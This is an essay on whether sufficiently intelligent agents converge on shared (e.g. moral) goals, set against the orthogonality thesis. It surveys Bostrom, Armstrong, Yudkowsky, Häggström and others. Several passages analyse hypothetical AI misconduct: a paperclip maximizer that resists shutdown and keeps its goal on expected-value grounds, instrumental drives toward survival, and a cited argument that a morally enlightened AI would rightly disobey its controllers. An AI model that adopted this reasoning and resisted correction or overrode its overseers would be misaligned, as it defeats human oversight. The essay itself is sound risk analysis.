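# The convergence (inevitability) thesis: must sufficiently intelligent agents come to share the same goals?

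## What the thesis says and how it conflicts with orthogonality

The convergence thesis, which some writers call the inevitability thesis, is the claim that every sufficiently intelligent agent ends up with the same final goal, or one of a few, whatever goal it started with. It is one answer to a question many people ask when they first hear about the dangers of advanced AI: wouldn't such a clever machine see that a pointless or cruel goal is not worth having? Most people who answer yes expect the machine to end up doing what is morally right. This version, called moral convergence, is the best known.

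The convergence thesis conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, named the orthogonality thesis in 2012, and his colleague Stuart Armstrong wrote a full-length defence of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been making similar arguments for years. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced AI.

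A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is a step toward something else, as money is for someone saving up to buy a boat. The stock example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined agent whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. If such an agent became powerful enough, it would turn the whole world, including people, into paperclips, without malice or confusion.

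Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He illustrates this with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner and so count as intelligent in Bostrom's sense. The philosophers Müller and Cannon object that the usual argument for AI danger needs a broader sense of the word, one that includes reasoning about which goals are worth having. The word can be used that way, but if good values are part of the definition, then convergence on good values is true by definition, and a paperclip maximizer that can outplan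 all of humanity is still just as dangerous.

### One agent is enough, or every agent must

Orthogonality is the claim that for almost every final goal, there is at least one possible agent that is highly intelligent and has that goal. Convergence is the claim that there is a small set of goals such that every sufficiently intelligent agent ends up with a goal from that set. Moral convergence would therefore be false if even one possible agent were sufficiently intelligent and still aimed only to maximize paperclips. The existence of a billion benevolent machines would not refute orthogonality, because intelligent agents with other goals could still be possible.

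The orthogonality thesis says "almost" because it has exceptions. Bostrom concedes that a very unintelligent system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), calls the thesis false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He keeps impossible goals, because an agent can try to disprove a basic law of logic even though it will fail.

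Armstrong also gives the plainest statement of convergence: "all human-designed superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals". By "small" he means smaller than the present range of human motivations, in which he includes those of religious saints, instinctive accountants and serial killers. Superintelligences that split among a few dozen moral outlooks could therefore still count as having converged.

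Orthogonality and convergence can both be false. Denying orthogonality only commits a person to what Armstrong calls incompleteness, the claim that there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence of our design could have. Convergence entails incompleteness, since it rules out every goal outside a small set, but incompleteness does not entail convergence. Suppose that no superintelligence could care about anything beyond its own sensors. None could have paperclips or human happiness as a final goal, so orthogonality would be false. But one machine might seek a bright red camera image, another silence in its microphone, and so on without end, so their goals would not have converged. Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a comment thread with Yudkowsky, agrees that "strong Inevitability" is unreasonable but replies that it is "not the only alternative to Orthogonality".

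In an earlier draft, posted online as *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong described incompleteness as the claim that there are "some goals" no superintelligence we design could have. That is too weak to contradict the orthogonality thesis, which is about "more or less any" goal and so allows a few exceptions. The published version changes "some goals" to "large categories of goals", which does contradict the thesis.

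The two theses also differ in how they treat time. Armstrong presents orthogonality as a thesis about possible states, namely that a highly intelligent agent with a given goal can exist. He says he is not trying to show how goals and intelligence vary over time. Convergence is usually understood as a thesis about where agents end up. Both could therefore be true if paperclip maximizers were possible but always lost interest in paperclips after a week of reflection. They conflict only if orthogonality covers agents that keep their goals.

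### Weak and strong orthogonality

Yudkowsky's version does cover them. His page *Orthogonality Thesis* on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment and other subjects, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. Suppose aliens offered us a fortune for every paperclip we made. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, so the goal is what computer scientists call tractable. The weak thesis is that, since the goal is tractable, some possible agent pursues it for its own sake. The strong thesis is that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or defective in its self-reflection, and that any difficulty it has comes from the goal itself.

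Some goals are hard for anyone to achieve. Yudkowsky's example is making a cryptographic hash (a scrambled numerical fingerprint) of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. We could not do that however much we were paid, so orthogonality does not require that an agent capable of doing it could exist.

Two superintelligences might both make paperclips, one because the aliens pay it and the other because paperclips are all it wants. If the second had to stay slightly less intelligent to avoid noticing that paperclips are pointless, it would fall behind the first. Strong orthogonality would then be false, though weak orthogonality might survive. Strong orthogonality would also fail if some goals were especially hard to hold on to. For example, Yudkowsky would count it as evidence against his view if an agent found it harder to ensure that it would keep wanting paperclips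 than to ensure that it would keep being nice to all sapient life.

In the comments on Arbital, Yudkowsky proposed that orthogonality is true if a paperclip maximizer can be, say, 95 percent as cognitively efficient as any rival with equal resources, and about as advanced in its technology. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had assumed a stricter standard, under which the efficiency gap must shrink toward zero as systems grow more sophisticated. He thought 99 percent confidence in the thesis was much too high even if it required only 50 percent efficiency, though he would call that weaker version at least very likely. Their views were closer than they sounded, since much of their disagreement was over what the thesis had to mean.

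### The same means for different ends

The convergence thesis is often confused with instrumental convergence because their names are similar. Instrumental convergence, the second thesis in Bostrom's 2012 paper, holds that agents with a wide range of final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. A paperclip maximizer and a machine whose goal is to cure malaria both need electricity, and both fail if someone switches them off early. Because this thesis is only about means, it is compatible with orthogonality, and Bostrom defended both. Soares and a colleague at MIRI later built formal models of instrumental convergence. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), it is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

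We can tell a shared means from a shared end by considering what the agent would do if the means stopped helping. Armstrong remarks that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once cooperation no longer served the AI's purpose. A paperclip maximizer would likewise let itself be melted down if that produced more paperclips overall, whereas an agent whose final goal was its own survival would not.

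### From convergence to inevitability

That difference matters for reading Yudkowsky, who uses survival to illustrate the view he opposes. On Arbital he contrasts orthogonality with "inevitablist theses" and gives two examples. In one, an AI built to make paperclips reflects on its goal, rejects it as stupid and comes to value all sapient life. In the other, every AI, however its makers build it, turns out to pursue only its own survival as a final end. Both are convergence theses in the full sense. Only the first is comforting, and someone convinced of convergence would still have to find out which goal agents converge on.

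The singular name, "Inevitability Thesis", was in use by January 2016, when Geraschenko and Yudkowsky had their exchange. On the archived Arbital page it appears only in leftover draft notes, which discuss the thesis without stating it. The only surviving wording is "every agent of sufficient cognitive power", which in the notes covers anything that can invent new technologies and build Dyson spheres (vast structures that capture a star's energy) in pursuit of long-term plans, whether or not it is conscious and however it responds to moral arguments. Any full statement of the thesis has to be a reconstruction. The likeliest is that there is some goal G such that every agent of sufficient cognitive power ends up pursuing G.

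The notes do fully define a weaker thesis, pragmatic inevitability, which holds that for some goal G, almost all the development methods open to humans produce an agent that behaves as if it were pursuing G, perhaps among other things. Other agents may be possible, but we wouldn't end up building them. Yudkowsky observes that futurists who mention in passing what AIs will "want" usually rely on a premise of this kind. He contrasts it with implementation dependence, the claim that the methods within human reach are varied enough to produce both AIs that share our values and AIs that don't. For anyone planning to build such a machine, this is the dispute that matters, and weak orthogonality does not settle it.

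### Possible, easy and likely

Whether something is possible, whether it is easy and whether it is likely are separate questions. Georges Perec showed that a novel without the letter *e* is possible by writing one, but such a novel is very hard to write and hardly anybody tries.

Bostrom defined orthogonality as a claim about what is possible. He warns in a footnote that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings, would be easy in practice. He also thinks it would be easier to build an AI that wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay than one with humanlike values. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from orthogonality. If anything, he is claiming that some goals suit artificial minds better than others.

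How likely an AI is to have a particular goal depends on further factors, including what developers want and what their methods produce. A person who fully accepts orthogonality could expect a catastrophe, or could expect no paperclip maximizers if they think that nearly everyone who builds AI wants it to be harmless and that making it harmless will prove manageable.

Writers confuse these questions, and the word "orthogonal" adds to the confusion because many readers take it to mean "uncorrelated". Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where each point stands for an agent that could exist. The graph doesn't show how many agents of each kind there will ever be. Armstrong is careful about this in places. He separates the agents that can exist in theory from those we could build, and for the second group he claims only that high intelligence puts "extremely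 little constraint" on their goals. He adds that his arguments make this more likely but don't prove it. Yet he opens with a list of scientists, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, to hint that intelligence and ethics vary independently. The list is weak evidence about how often the two occur together in people, whereas the thesis he goes on to defend is about which agents can exist.

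Geraschenko complained that people defend orthogonality in a form that is "true-but-useless" and then rely on one that is "useful-but-implausible", perhaps without noticing the switch. An exchange that the economist Bryan Caplan published the same year shows how easily this happens. Caplan (2016) reports that Yudkowsky summed up orthogonality for him in several claims, including that intelligence can serve any compact goal and that AIs are not automatically nice. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" and assumed that the other claims meant roughly the same thing. The claims differ, because someone who denies that AIs are automatically nice rejects only moral convergence, and a believer in incompleteness can do that too.

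### Where a changing goal comes to rest

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) presents an idea he credits to Armstrong, in which every possible final goal is a point in a space. A superintelligent agent that revises its goal traces a path through the space, and the path may settle at a point where the agent, on reflection, leaves its goal alone. All these positions can then be seen as answers to the question of how many such points there are.

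Suppose one agent wants paperclips, another wants to win at Go, and a third wants to preserve ecosystems. If the space of goals has a single resting point, all three end up there. In moral convergence, that point is the goal prescribed by an objectively true morality. This requires that such a morality exist, that intelligent agents can learn it, and that knowing it moves them to act. Even the ecosystem agent would have to change its goal, unless true morality required ecosystem preservation and nothing else.

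If there are a few resting points, the starting goal matters, but only roughly. Each resting point has a basin of attraction, the region of starting goals that lead to it. The paperclip agent and the Go agent might reach the same resting point while the ecosystem agent reached a different one. Häggström concludes that designers would need to learn which resting points are good and start the machine in the right basin. They would have less freedom than under orthogonality, but a slightly wrong starting goal would still lead to a good resting point as long as it was in the right basin.

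Orthogonality corresponds to a space in which most points are resting points. The three agents then keep their goals, so a slightly wrong goal stays slightly wrong. Häggström also allows for a space with no resting points, where the three agents keep changing their goals forever. Convergence would be false there, and so would any version of orthogonality that implies that goals last.

This picture is rough. "Most" points means little without a way to measure regions of the space, and there is no obvious way to measure goals. Counting resting points also ignores the size of their basins. There could be thousands of stable goals, yet almost every machine that people know how to build might start in the same basin. In that case, weak orthogonality and pragmatic inevitability would both be true.

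## The case that intelligence leads to morality

The case for moral convergence rests on four claims. The first is moral realism, the view that some moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks or wants. The second is that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn these truths. The third is universalist moral internalism, the view that any agent that understands these truths has a motive to act on them. The fourth is that this motive outweighs everything else the agent wants.

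If all four claims are true, a paperclip maximizer can't remain one for long. It has to study people to outwit them, so it reads what they have written about right and wrong, and since it is smarter than they are, it works out which parts are true. It sees that killing everyone to make paperclips would be wrong, and it wants to avoid doing that more than it wants paperclips, even if nobody built any kindness into it.

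The computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds the usual story odd for this reason. In that story, the machine learns moral philosophy better than any human so that it can deceive us, yet never uses what it has learned to question its own goal. Aaronson accepts that this is possible but denies that it is trivially so.

A blog post, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), gives the argument a more general form, the "motivating belief objection". If some true beliefs motivate anyone who holds them, and agents acquire more true beliefs as they become more intelligent, then a superintelligence must have some goals and can't have others. Hume would have rejected this, because he thought beliefs motivate nobody without a desire. Bostrom also has replies that don't depend on Hume. The blogger adds that a staunch moral realist will expect moral beliefs to override whatever final goal the machine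 started with. He is drawn to a version of the objection but thinks it is uncertain enough that we should proceed as if orthogonality were true.

Häggström calls the combination of realism, "cognitivism" and "internalism" the Moral Realism Tall Order. By cognitivism he means that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truths. Philosophers usually use the word for the view that moral judgments are beliefs, which can be true or false, rather than expressions of feeling. Someone who thinks that all moral judgments are false beliefs is a cognitivist in the usual sense, but thinks there are no moral truths for a machine to learn. Häggström's internalism is also stronger than the usual kind, because it holds that knowing the moral truths compels the agent to act on them, whatever its other motives. Ordinary internalism allows for a smoker who sincerely judges that she ought to stop,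 feels some pull to do so, and lights another cigarette.

When someone seems to know that something is wrong but doesn't care at all, internalists usually say that the person doesn't really grasp that it is wrong and knows only that others call it wrong. If they are right, a machine could pass every ethics exam without grasping any moral truth. This reply protects internalism but makes it less likely that intelligence is enough to learn what is right.

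### How likely is it that all four claims are true?

In 2020, 1,785 philosophers completed the most recent survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show that 62 percent of those who answered accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and 26 percent anti-realism. On moral motivation, 41 percent favored internalism and 39 percent externalism, which holds that a person can judge something right without having any motive to do it. PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* adds that 12 percent were undecided and 6 percent thought the question too unclear to answer. In the departments where results can be compared with 2009, internalism led by five points in 2009 and trailed by nearly four in 2020.

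The survey also found 69 percent support for cognitivism, but in the usual sense of the word, so the figure isn't evidence about whether a machine could learn moral truths. The survey didn't include questions on whether the moral motive outweighs all others, or whether internalism applies to every possible mind, not just human ones. The closest question was about practical reason. Only 19 percent favored a Kantian view, on which reason itself can require us to act morally, while 31 percent favored a Humean view, on which reason serves our desires. The largest group, 39 percent, favored an Aristotelian view.

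The share of philosophers who hold a view is not the probability that it is true. But suppose, purely for illustration, that moral realism has a 62 percent chance of being true. Suppose also that if it is, there is a 70 percent chance that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truths. If so, there is a 40 percent chance that knowing them gives every such agent a motive, and if that is true as well, a 50 percent chance that the motive wins. The chance that all four claims are true is then

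0.62 × 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.50 ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 percent. A reader who prefers 80 percent at every stage still gets only 41 percent, and to reach even odds each figure would have to be about 84 percent. These sums measure the strength of this one argument, and someone could believe in moral convergence on other grounds. Häggström, who is skeptical of the Tall Order, gives it some probability all the same. He concludes that it lowers the risk of catastrophe without removing it.

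### Moral truths and mathematical truths

Defenders of moral convergence often compare morality with mathematics. A human, a machine and an extraterrestrial can all prove the same theorem. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will come to agree about them.

Others take the comparison further. They argue that a machine that takes over the world will need calculus and will surely know that there are no married bachelors. It can't learn either of these by observation, so if it can discover such abstract facts, they see no reason it couldn't discover moral ones too. A mind that could reason about everything except morality would, they say, be as strange as one that could reason about everything except black holes. Being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer doesn't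 refute this argument, because we can also imagine a brilliant creationist, yet we still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution.

One blogger who argues this way is about 85 percent confident in moral realism. Yet he thinks the orthogonality thesis has close to a 50 percent chance of being true, and that AI has about an 8 percent chance of ending humanity.

The comparison with mathematics bears mainly on whether intelligent agents can learn moral truths, and even there it is weak. Mathematicians can often expose a mistake by deriving a contradiction from it, but a moral mistake need not lead to one. Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The man has no false beliefs about pain or the calendar, and his preferences don't conflict with one another. If Parfit was right to call him irrational, a person can reason without error and still be wrong about what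 matters, so it isn't clear why better reasoning would change the man's preferences. Some moral realists accept the orthogonality thesis for this reason.

The blogger answers that reasoning lets us see new truths as well as make our existing beliefs consistent, and that better reasoners see more of these truths. Perhaps that is how people come to recognize that pain on a Tuesday is as bad as the same pain on any other day. But this amounts to saying that we have a capacity for moral insight, and a machine could be superb at prediction and planning without it.

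Geometry is a less helpful precedent for this argument. Mathematicians found that they could deny Euclid's axiom about parallel lines without contradicting themselves, and that doing so produced other geometries. They agree about what follows from each set of axioms. Superintelligences might similarly agree about what follows from utilitarianism and what follows from the Ten Commandments, but still pursue a goal unrelated to either, such as making paperclips.

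Besides, theorems don't imply anything about what anyone should do. Sekatskaya accepts that recognizing an obligation doesn't force an agent to fulfill it, since a free agent can do wrong. She claims only a "decent chance" for a different reason, which is that we don't know what the moral truths are or how anyone would discover them. She also doesn't expect a morally enlightened machine to be obedient, because it would have a duty to disobey us if it found that the values we had given it conflicted with the true ones. She thinks it would reject any code that treated it as a mere tool, and concludes that agreement of this kind is incompatible with trying to control AI by force.

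### Gewirth's argument from agency

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from the bare fact of being an agent. His argument, published in 1978, is attractive to believers in convergence because it doesn't begin by assuming any moral truths, and because it appeals to something that an intelligent machine might be expected to care about, its own consistency. By an agent Gewirth means anything that acts for purposes and can reason. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, lists the main steps, which the agent goes through in the first person. In slightly condensed form they are:

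1. I do something voluntarily, for some purpose.
2. That purpose is good, by my own definition of "good".
3. I need freedom and well-being to act for any purpose at all.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods.
5. I therefore have a right to them, so others ought not to take them away.
6. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes, so every other such agent has it too.

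An agent that follows this argument to its conclusion and then violates the rights of others contradicts itself. A paperclip maximizer, for example, wants to make paperclips, and it would notice that it can't make any if someone locks it up or cuts its power. It would therefore claim a right against such treatment, and then find that it had granted us the same right.

Kornai, then at the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, proposed using Gewirth's argument as a safety guarantee. No machine can square the circle with ruler and compass, however intelligent it is and whatever it wants. Kornai thought that if logicians could turn Gewirth's argument into an equally solid proof, it would "trump the Orthogonality Thesis" for any AI able to follow it. He claimed only that such a machine would do no harm, not that it would be benevolent. Critics had complained that Gewirth reduces evil to a logical error.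 Kornai replied that this was the point, since more competent machines would then stop less competent ones from doing evil.

The standard objection is to the step from "I need this" to "I have a right to it". A chess player may need her opponent to overlook a knight, but she doesn't think the opponent has a duty to overlook it. Similarly, a machine could need electricity and fight anyone who tried to cut off its supply, without ever thinking that they were wronging it. Gewirth answers that an agent who claims no such right must accept that others are allowed to take away its freedom, and that it can't accept this while regarding its freedom as necessary. But the chess player does accept that her opponent is allowed to take the knight, and only hopes it won't happen. Recognizing its needs doesn't require an agent to start thinking in terms of rights and duties.

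Computers have helped to clarify the argument. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) encodes Gewirth's reasoning for a computer and describes the work as a first step toward assessing Kornai's claim. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) reports that theorem provers helped to find and fix some minor flaws in the argument, and that it remains controversial. Theorem provers can't settle the dispute, because confirming that a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't show that a machine has to accept those premises.

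Unlike squaring the circle, contradicting oneself is possible, and people do it every day. Kornai concedes this and cites Robert Nozick's remark that a philosopher can only offer rational reasons to be rational. He also worries that machines might not recognize us as agents. Few people have qualms about poisoning termites, and a superintelligence might see us in a similar way.

Even if the argument works, it implies only that the paperclip maximizer must not harm us, and the machine could keep its final goal. One machine could still aim to make paperclips and another to win at Go, as long as both respected the rights of other agents. That would satisfy people worried about extinction, but it is closer to incompleteness than to convergence.

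The idea still has supporters. *Safety without alignment* (2023) repeats that Gewirth's principle binds any human or machine if his argument is sound. In the slides for a talk, *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, Kornai (2025) suggests that language models could easily become agents that declare they set their own goals, and that by declaring this they would submit to the principle. The declaration would supply the first step of Gewirth's argument, but the problem is in the move from the fourth step to the fifth.

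### Why would a machine stop short of questioning its goal?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) contrast an ordinary chess program, which knows nothing beyond the board, with the kind of chess computer imagined by people who worry about AI. That computer realizes that it needs electricity, studies its opponents' psychology, and concludes that killing everyone would be the safest way to win. To do this, it has to think beyond the game, as people do when they let a child win or stop playing because something more important has come up. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think far enough beyond the game to threaten humanity would be unable to go a little further and ask whether winning is worth it.

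Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. On the usual account, it can think "I can win if I pay the human a bribe", plan to rob a bank for the money, and conclude that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. Yet it apparently can't think that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary, because humans reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised ones. Anyone who says that something far more intelligent would not do so needs to explain why.

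Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could think about all these things, since we can. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goal, but he doubts that reflection would usually change it. He points out that an AI can consider an idea without being able to conclude that it is true. Any superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but the more intelligent it is, the less likely it is to believe so. Another example is the idea that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If "utility" means games of Go won, the idea is false, because the number of wins is one of the things held equal. If it means pleasure minus suffering, the idea may well be true, in which case the machine will agree with it but still carry on with its plan.

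This seems right as far as it goes. A Go player has a reason to think about its power cable, because it can't win without power, but thinking about whether Go matters won't help it win. So the line between the two kinds of thinking isn't arbitrary. To change the machine's mind, Müller and Cannon need a moral fact that it can't recognize and then ignore, which brings them back to internalism. They do consider moral insight without moral motivation, and reply that several traditions in ethics, including Kant's, hold that real insight brings motivation with it. They also wonder whether a superintelligence might then lack motivation altogether, and whether such a machine would be dangerous. But the Go player is strongly motivated to win at Go.

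Häggström's account of why people question their goals is less convincing. He suggests that we do so because we are confused about what we want, and that a machine with a clear goal would not have this problem. Müller and Cannon could fairly ask how he knows that a very intelligent machine would have a clear and lasting final goal. He admits to "a bit of circularity" here, because his defense assumes that such goals are possible, which they aren't if the Tall Order is true.

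Müller and Cannon also suggest that defenders of orthogonality could save it by adopting relativism, the view that any goal is as good as any other, which would leave nothing to discuss. Häggström calls this a straw man, and says he doubts moral realism but still argues about ethics almost every day. Moral realists can also defend orthogonality without relativism, by holding that turning people into paperclips is objectively wrong but that a superintelligence could know this and do it anyway.

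### Why a moral machine might still destroy us

Even if moral convergence is true, our survival depends on what morality requires. Häggström cites an example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so the right thing to do is whatever produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. A superintelligence that had converged on this view would want to turn as much matter as possible into hedonium, the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains produce pleasure far less efficiently, so it would take us apart and use our atoms to make hedonium.

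Even without utilitarianism, moral convergence could lead to outcomes that most people who find it reassuring presumably don't want. Kornai can imagine machines that decide, on moral grounds, to kill everyone except one family, like Noah's, and start afresh. Müller and Cannon see some merit in the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse it and note that extinction might not involve harming anyone. They say it would be strange to call extinction a "risk" if it were best.

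Bostrom proposed a compromise in which a superintelligence converts almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium but sets aside the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could flourish for billions of years. That would leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. But Häggström explains that the proposal assumes that hedonistic utilitarianism is true and the full Tall Order is not, so that the designers can still choose what the machine will value. If machines inevitably converged on hedonistic utilitarianism, nobody could reserve the Milky Way.

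## Why Bostrom, Armstrong and Yudkowsky reject the thesis

Bostrom doesn't think machines would inevitably converge on hedonistic utilitarianism or any other morality, and he argues this without denying that there are moral truths. Orthogonality is easiest to defend if Hume was right that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire. But Bostrom describes three ways it could be true even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves.

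A machine could have a standing desire strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs gave it. It would know that killing people for their atoms is wrong and feel some reluctance, but do it anyway. Or it could become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it. Or its design could be so alien that nothing in it plays the part that beliefs and desires play in us, so a theory about how beliefs motivate would not apply to it.

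Believers in moral convergence will reply that no standing desire can outweigh the moral motive. Bostrom doesn't argue that they are wrong, but he makes clear that their thesis depends on this claim, because it isn't enough for moral beliefs to motivate an agent to some degree.

The blogger who is 85 percent confident in moral realism argues against the standing desire. He says developers can't write desires directly into an AI. They train it and get whatever desires emerge, and if they could write desires in, they could choose good ones. He also thinks strong desires give way to reflection. Evolution gave people a sense of disgust, but many have reasoned their way out of moral views that rested on it. Similarly, he expects that a paperclip maximizer that had felt pleasure would realize pleasure was more worth producing than paperclips.

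His point about training concerns the machines we are likely to build, so it doesn't affect whether a machine with an overriding desire could exist. Training might also produce such a desire by accident. People who argue themselves out of disgust usually care about something else, such as fairness to the people who disgust them. A machine that cares only about paperclips has no other concern for an argument to appeal to, unless moral beliefs can create one on their own.

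### A mind without moral insight

Bostrom suggests that moral understanding might require a separate faculty, which would make it easier to believe that a brilliant machine could fail to form the motivating beliefs. Parfit imagines a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. This man may lack some sensitivity to reasons and still plan well, and a machine might likewise lack what it needs to understand moral facts fully.

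One critic replies that the indifference of Parfit's man to pain on future Tuesdays does make him a bad planner for some goals. If he wanted to suffer as little as possible over his whole life, he would keep moving pain to Tuesdays and end up suffering more. But the man knows exactly how much pain he will feel on Tuesday. If someone paid him to plan the least painful year for a stranger, he would have all the information he needed. He plans badly for minimizing his own lifetime suffering only because that isn't his goal.

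The same critic has a better argument about goals that affect people. A machine whose plan would harm people can't predict well how they will try to stop it unless it understands morality, and if that understanding motivates it, it will drop the plan. On this argument, no superintelligence could have a goal that harmed us, except in cases such as a plan whose effects nobody notices until it is too late, or a machine so powerful that it doesn't matter what people do.

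To predict people, however, a machine needs to know what they believe about right and wrong, including where they are mistaken. A historian can predict that a medieval monk will refuse meat on a Friday without thinking it would be a sin for him to eat it. The machine would need to know the moral truth only if people's behavior followed that truth rather than their opinions about it. Even then, as the critic concedes, the machine might learn the truth only implicitly, without being motivated by it.

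### Questions of fact and questions of value

Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. "The sun is shining" doesn't imply "I ought to go outside" unless we add something like "it is better to be warm than cold". On Arbital, Yudkowsky relies on only a weak form of this idea, that an agent can answer many factual questions without considering what is good or bad. Such questions include "How many paperclips will there be if I do this?" and "Which action would lead to a lot of paperclips?" A paperclip maximizer only has to answer questions like these and then take the action it has found.

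A paperclip maximizer that takes someone apart for their atoms does so because it correctly predicts that this will lead to more paperclips, not because it thinks human life has little value. Yudkowsky prefers this description to one in which the machine has a rival scale of values with paperclips at the top. If it had such a scale, we would want to know why such an intelligent machine didn't notice that ours was better justified. But a machine that only predicts numbers of paperclips never compares justifications. Even when it rewrites its own code, it picks the version it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. We could learn a lot about manufacturing by watching it, but nothing about ethics, so a moral realist can accept this account.

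Yudkowsky argues that a mind without curiosity need not fall behind in science. If studying electromagnetism leads to more paperclips in the long run, he says, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips can see this as well as we can.

He also considers whether such arguments prove too much, since they might equally show that some brilliant minds think 2 + 2 = 5. He concedes that this is a problem for the loosest argument for orthogonality, which appeals to the sheer number of possible minds. If a mind takes a million bits to describe, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and it would be surprising if none wanted paperclips. It would be just as surprising if none thought that 2 + 2 = 5, but we would expect such a mind to be weak or defective. Hume's distinction explains the difference. A machine that can't add will order the wrong amount of steel, whereas wanting paperclips doesn't lead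 to errors about anything in the physical world. So anyone who compares moral truths to mathematical ones needs to explain what a paperclip maximizer would get wrong besides morality.

This is awkward for universalist moral internalists, who think that anyone who understands what is right must be motivated to do it. Arbital lists their options. They can deny that a machine that builds Dyson spheres is intelligent, or deny that it truly understands what is right, even if it perfectly predicts what people will say and think about the subject. Either reply preserves their principle, but the machine would still make paperclips. They can also bet that the reasoning about the machine has a hidden flaw, or that such a mind must be damaged in a way that makes it less capable. Engineers could at least look for a loss of capability.

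Another option is nihilism. If a true moral argument must persuade everyone, and none persuades a paperclip maximizer, then no moral argument is true. Yudkowsky thinks this reasoning undermines itself, because the maximizer doesn't care whether values have to persuade everyone. The remaining option is to give up universalist internalism. More modest internalists can keep their view, since they say only that people who call something right imply that it motivates them.

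### Gandhi's pill

Yudkowsky argues that an agent that reflects on its goals will tend to keep them. In his example, Gandhi doesn't want people to be murdered, and someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill. If Gandhi knows what the pill does, he refuses it, because he expects that taking it would lead to more murders. Bostrom calls this tendency "goal-content integrity" and counts it among the instrumental goals that most agents share.

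Suppose a paperclip maximizer is considering whether to care about ecosystems instead. If it keeps its goal, it has a 60 percent chance of making a billion paperclips and a 40 percent chance that alarmed humans will switch it off before it makes any. If it switches, nobody will bother it, but it will make only a million paperclips, to hold its field notes together. The expected numbers of paperclips are

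keep the goal: 0.6 × 1,000,000,000 + 0.4 × 0 = 600,000,000

switch: 1,000,000

so it keeps its goal. It would do the same with only a 1 percent chance of avoiding the off switch, since the expected number would still be ten million. Switching wins only if that chance is below 0.1 percent. Both sums leave out the ecosystems it would save, because it doesn't yet care about them.

The argument for keeping a goal doesn't apply in the same way to beliefs. If you think the sky is green, you expect any future self who thinks it is blue to be wrong, so you may not want to become that person. But a mind that understands how its sensors work expects to learn something by looking up, so it has a reason to let its belief depend on what it sees. Arbital points out that a paperclip maximizer has no similar reason to let its goal depend on what it sees, because that wouldn't lead to more paperclips.

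The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view, see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips, and switch goals. Häggström replied that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximizer, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This reply is suspicious because it would explain away any counterexample, and Häggström admits that this part of his defense is somewhat circular.

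The calculation above has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the machine compares its options only by the number of paperclips. If understanding morality gave the machine another motive, it would consider other things too, and might choose to switch goals. The example of Gandhi's pill is a good reason to think that reflecting on a goal doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to abandon it, but it doesn't rule out that learning something could give the agent a new motive.

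### When it pays to switch

An agent can sometimes serve its current goal better by adopting a different one. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems kidnaps the paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the maximizer refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximizer obeys, the kidnapper will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximizer adopts the new goal. Häggström notes that this may not work on a machine that follows functional decision theory, an account of rational choice intended partly to let agents make themselves immune to blackmail.

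Bostrom lists other exceptions. An agent might change its goal to win the trust of potential partners, or because it wants to be the kind of agent that has certain values, such as compassion. It might also delete part of its goal that takes up a lot of memory and will almost never matter.

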